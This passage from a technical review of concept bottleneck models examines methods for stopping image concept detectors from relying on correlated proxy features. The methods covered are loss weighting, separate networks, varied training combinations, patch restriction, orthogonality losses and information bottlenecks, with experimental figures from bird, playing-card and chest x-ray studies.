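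Networks trained with weighting still did much worse than networks trained on data with a correlation that low. Weighting removed about 31% of the errors at a correlation of 0.94, and 41% to 55% at the weaker correlations. Weighting probably falls short because it adds no new images, so at 0.94 the detector still has only about 300 independent samples to learn from.

The best weight also varied from case to case. Heidemann and colleagues compared the weights on test images in which the concepts were uncorrelated, but someone working with real photographs would usually have no such images and would need another way to choose a weight.

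At a correlation of 1, as with the octagon and the word "stop", there is nothing to weight.

Weighting the loss is also harder on real datasets because, as Heidemann and colleagues point out, they usually have more than one highly correlated pair of concepts. The 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs, and the same photograph can be an independent sample for one pair and a dependent sample for another. With class-level labels, all the independent samples for a pair may come from a few species, so a network can lower the weighted loss by learning to recognise those species better.

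Weighting also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose that 3% of images are truly independent samples and 3% of the labels for one of the two concepts are wrong at random. About 5.8% of the images then look like independent samples, and half of those are mislabelled dependent ones. A weight of 14 would give the mislabelled images as much influence on the detector as the real independent samples.

### One network for each concept

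Heidemann and colleagues also trained a separate network for each shape to protect shapes outside the correlated pair, some of which a shared network had learned badly. This mostly worked. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders rose from 77.2% with a shared network to 98.3% with a separate one. When tori always appeared with icospheres, accuracy on spheres rose from 82.3% to 99.5%.

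Using separate networks did not solve the problem for the correlated pair itself. When cylinders always appeared with icospheres, accuracy on cylinders rose by 14.3 points and accuracy on icospheres fell by 15.7. Across the 15 pairs, the sum of the two accuracies changed by between −1.4 and +3.4 points. This is expected at a correlation of 1, because the two networks then receive the same images with the same labels and so learn the same task.

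Weaker correlations leave some room for improvement, but the unweighted results in the table above also come from separate networks, which scored only 71.9% and 75.6% at a correlation of 0.94. A separate network still receives the whole image, so it can use the companion as easily as a shared network can.

Bader and colleagues tried the method on birds. On SUB, the separate networks predicted "absent" for almost everything and detected the new attribute in only 0.39% of cases. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was also low, at 79.4% over all 112 concepts, compared with 96.7% for a shared network trained on the same kind of labels.

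This looks more like a training failure than a test of the idea. Attributes were balanced in the rendered scenes, but most bird attributes are rare, and a network that learns one rare attribute gets far less information from each photograph than one that learns 112 attributes. Better training might produce working detectors, but nothing in the SUB result suggests that they wouldn't rely on proxies.

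A version that needs less computation keeps one shared network and separates only the last step. Saralajew and colleagues gave each concept its own projection of the shared features, which raised concept accuracy from 82.5% to 95.8%. They attribute the gain to a peculiarity of their scoring method, which makes concepts compete if they share a projection. However, the scores also became more informative about the species, which a linear classifier could identify from them 72.1% of the time, up from 64.7%.

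### More varied combinations

If the trouble is that concepts rarely appear apart, the obvious remedy is to collect images in which they do. Raman and colleagues tested this by training on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in a dataset. They scored the detectors with a measure called locality intervention:

locality intervention = (1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where x′ can be any image in the dataset with the same label for concept j as x. The measure compares a picture of a black-billed bird with all the other pictures of black-billed birds, finds the one with the most different output for "black bill", and averages that difference over the concepts. Unlike locality leakage, it uses only existing images, so nobody can object that the pictures are unnatural.

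More combinations lowered the score on all three datasets. With half of the combinations, it was 0.14 on both the bird photographs and COCO, and 0.06 on the generated triangles and squares.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Raman and colleagues removed combinations by removing the images that showed them, so the detectors trained on fewer combinations were also trained on fewer images. On birds with class-level labels, removing half of the combinations means removing about half of the species, and a detector will naturally give more erratic outputs for species it has never seen.

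A low score also doesn't rule out a proxy. A detector that identified every bird's species and output that species' attributes with full confidence would give the same output for all black-billed birds and score 0. A detector that always output "absent" would also score 0. The standard CBM trained on all the bird combinations still failed the masking test.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, offer better evidence for the same remedy. They left the CBM unchanged and varied only the data. Each picture showed three playing cards, every card was a concept, and the class was the type of hand in three-card poker. There were three sets of 10,000 pictures:

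- In the random set, the cards came from the full pack of 52, so one card said almost nothing about the others.
- In the poker set, each type of hand was about equally common, so some cards appeared together more often than others.
- In the fixed set, each of the six types of hand always consisted of the same three cards, and the whole set used only 11 cards.

Every labelled card was visible in all three sets. Wrong labels, which complicate most results on birds, therefore can't explain any difference between them.

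Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which pixels mattered. The method divides an output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the image. In the random and poker sets, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, close to the third expected if relevance were spread evenly over three cards.

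In the fixed set, the share was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts appeared only in the same hand, so the data gave no way to tell them apart. A little variety in the accompanying cards helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will rely on the right card. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two hands alongside different cards, and their detectors relied mainly on the right card. The five of diamonds appeared in three hands, but its detector still drew on the five of clubs.

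Relevance maps share the general weaknesses of saliency maps. For the random set, ordinary accuracy is stronger evidence, because random hands are already an uncorrelated test set. The detectors were correct on 99.93% of the cards. Always answering "absent" would give 94.2%, and predicting one card from another could not do much better, so the detectors had learned to recognise the cards themselves.

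The fixed set had the highest accuracy, 99.99%, but the worst maps. Furby and colleagues did not test those detectors on new hands, which would have shown how often they confused one card with another.

Their results on chest x-rays are less clear. They trained on about 223,000 images individually labelled for 13 observations, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, and also on smaller sets with class-level labels. The maps for different observations highlighted different regions after training with individual labels, but much the same region after training with class-level labels.

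Even with individual labels, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the outlines radiologists drew, and for some observations the class-level detectors did better. The largest class-level set had only about 45,000 images, so the two approaches differed in the amount of data as well as the labels.

Training images in which concepts vary independently can remove the cause of the problem, which no change to the loss can do. But such images are hard to collect when a combination is rare in nature, as it would be if very few white-chested birds had dark tails. Heidemann and colleagues suggested generating images with independent concepts, but the work on SUB shows how laborious this is.

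### Changing how training runs

Raman and colleagues also tried several standard ways to reduce overfitting. They judged each method by locality leakage, their worst-case measure of sensitivity to pixels outside a concept's region. All the tests used generated triangles and squares.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early stopping, after 5 to 50 passes through the data | Leakage rose along with accuracy; detectors with perfect accuracy had a leakage of at least 0.9 |
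| Weight decay, which penalises large weights | The strongest setting reduced leakage to about 0.5, but accuracy fell too |
| Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images | Leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| A direct connection from the image to the class prediction | Leakage stayed near 1 in networks with five or seven layers |

None of these changes produced a detector that was both accurate and insensitive to the rest of the picture. The table shows only that the changes did not protect the detectors against an optimiser. It does not rule out that they can reduce reliance on proxies, because these pictures contained no proxies and an ordinary CBM had already done well on them in the masking test.

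Early stopping and weight decay may not help with correlated concepts. A network tends to learn the easier feature first, so stopping early could leave a detector of the harder concept relying on the companion's feature. Weight decay can also favour the easier feature. If the companion's feature is ±2 and the concept's own feature is ±1, the companion's feature needs only half the weight to move the score as far, so it incurs a smaller penalty. These are predictions from a very small model, and an experiment on the rendered shapes could easily test them.

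### Restricting or showing the location

Another remedy is to limit how much of the image each concept score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues compared three patch sizes for their small-patch model with a version that could use the whole image. They trained the models on class-level labels and measured how well a linear classifier predicted the species from the concept scores.

| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
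|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Smaller patches removed most of the information about the species. They also removed information needed to detect the concepts, since a patch of 9 pixels can't contain a wing pattern or the shape of a bill. At that size, the detectors were less accurate than the bird networks that almost always predicted "absent".

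Restricting a detector to a small region stops it from combining clues across the bird, but it can still use the wrong region. The 33-pixel model scored wings, bodies and tails from the head, and one patch of the head may be enough to recognise the species.

Training the model jointly to predict concepts and species can undo part of the benefit. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose from 42.8% to 55.0%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

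Other designs try to make the model predict each concept from the right part of the image. Jeon and colleagues give each concept a prototype, a typical image feature that the model learns from similar-looking local regions. Large pretrained models help match each prototype with its concept, and the prototypes then indicate which region to predict the concept from. Jeon and colleagues report better localisation than in earlier CBMs trained without human labels, with comparable classification accuracy. *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a written description, to mark concepts in the training images.

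Neither requires people to draw boxes, but the locations are only as accurate as the pretrained models. If such a model has learned from captions that Blue Jays have blue crowns, it may detect a blue crown on a Blue Jay whatever colour the crown is.

Saralajew and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this kind of guidance. In a deep network, the feature at one position can contain information from much of the image, so a detector that uses the feature at the tail can still depend on the chest. A map that peaks on the tail shows the position of the feature the detector used, but not which pixels determined that feature.

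Cropping the image before it enters the network avoids this problem, and it has passed a harder test than any other method here. In the experiments by Ngo and colleagues described earlier, networks given crops recognised nearly every part of imaginary birds with new combinations of parts. On SUB's more realistic pictures, they scored 11.5 points higher than a network given the whole bird.

That is a modest improvement on separated concepts. A crop of a real bird's head still shows its bill, eye and crown together, so a detector for one can learn to rely on the others. The method also needs the location of each part at test time, and it can't help with concepts such as size that have no single location.

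### Keeping representations apart

Some methods try to prevent concepts from sharing the same internal features. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, proposed a concept orthogonal loss. It compares the vectors q that the network computes for the images in a training batch:

loss = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|,

where d₁ adds up the cosine similarities of pairs of images that have the same label for a concept, and d₂ does so for pairs with different labels. Minimising it makes the vectors of matching images point the same way and those of differing images perpendicular. The network adds this to the usual losses.

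On CUB, the loss raised the concept accuracy of a joint CBM from 93.2% to 96.4% and that of a CEM from 94.8% to 97.0%. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou suggest that the loss keeps models from relying on irrelevant concepts. The formula gives little reason to expect this, because each image has one vector q for all its concepts. The loss therefore separates images with a black bill from images without one, but doesn't separate the concept "black bill" from "black head".

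With class-level labels, the loss may even encourage the network to rely on a proxy. Two photographs of the same species have the same label for every concept, so the loss always pulls their vectors together. The network can achieve a low loss by recognising the species, which would also raise concept accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran one test that breaks a correlation. They gave each species its own background colour in 80% of the training images and 30% of the test images. Their model, which also learns to predict the species directly from the features it uses for concepts, identified the species correctly in 35.4% of test images without the orthogonal loss and 36.2% with it. Results varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the difference could be chance. The test measured only species accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any concept detector stopped using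 a proxy.

The face editing by Erogullari and colleagues comes closest to testing concept directions found by probes on separated concepts. When they used a perpendicular necktie direction, the edits mostly stopped adding moustaches.

Two perpendicular directions can each still mix two attributes. If u₁ and u₂ are again a network's own perpendicular directions for neckties and moustaches, then for any nonzero r, the directions u₁ + r · u₂ and u₂ − r · u₁ are also perpendicular, but each contains some of both attributes. An orthogonality penalty therefore narrows the choice of directions without identifying the right pair. If the network's own directions for two attributes are not perpendicular, the penalty rules out the right pair.

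Information-bottleneck methods limit how much a representation can contain. If Zⱼ is the representation of concept j, X the image and Cⱼ the label, a typical objective is to minimise

β · I(Zⱼ; X) − I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ).

The first term penalises information about the image, and the second rewards information about the concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this principle to CBMs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it to analyse leakage, which it defines as information in the representation from outside the set of concepts.

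Such a penalty works better against leakage than against proxies. Suppose that blue foreheads and blue crowns each appear in half of the pictures, with a correlation of 0.89. A forehead detector that detects the blue forehead keeps one bit of information about the image, and so does one that detects the blue crown instead, so both incur the same penalty. Only the second term favours the first detector, because the forehead gives one bit of information about the forehead label and the crown gives 0.69 bits. The ordinary concept loss is already lower for the first detector. At a correlation of 1, neither term can distinguish the two detectors.

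Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 is a simple bottleneck of this kind, and Saralajew and colleagues measured its effect on a jointly trained CBM. With concept labels for each photograph, a linear classifier correctly identified the species from the concept values 57.2% of the time before rounding and 52.1% after. With class-level labels, the figures were 69.0% and 68.5%. Rounding barely lowered accuracy with class-level labels because a correct list of class-level concepts already identifies the species.
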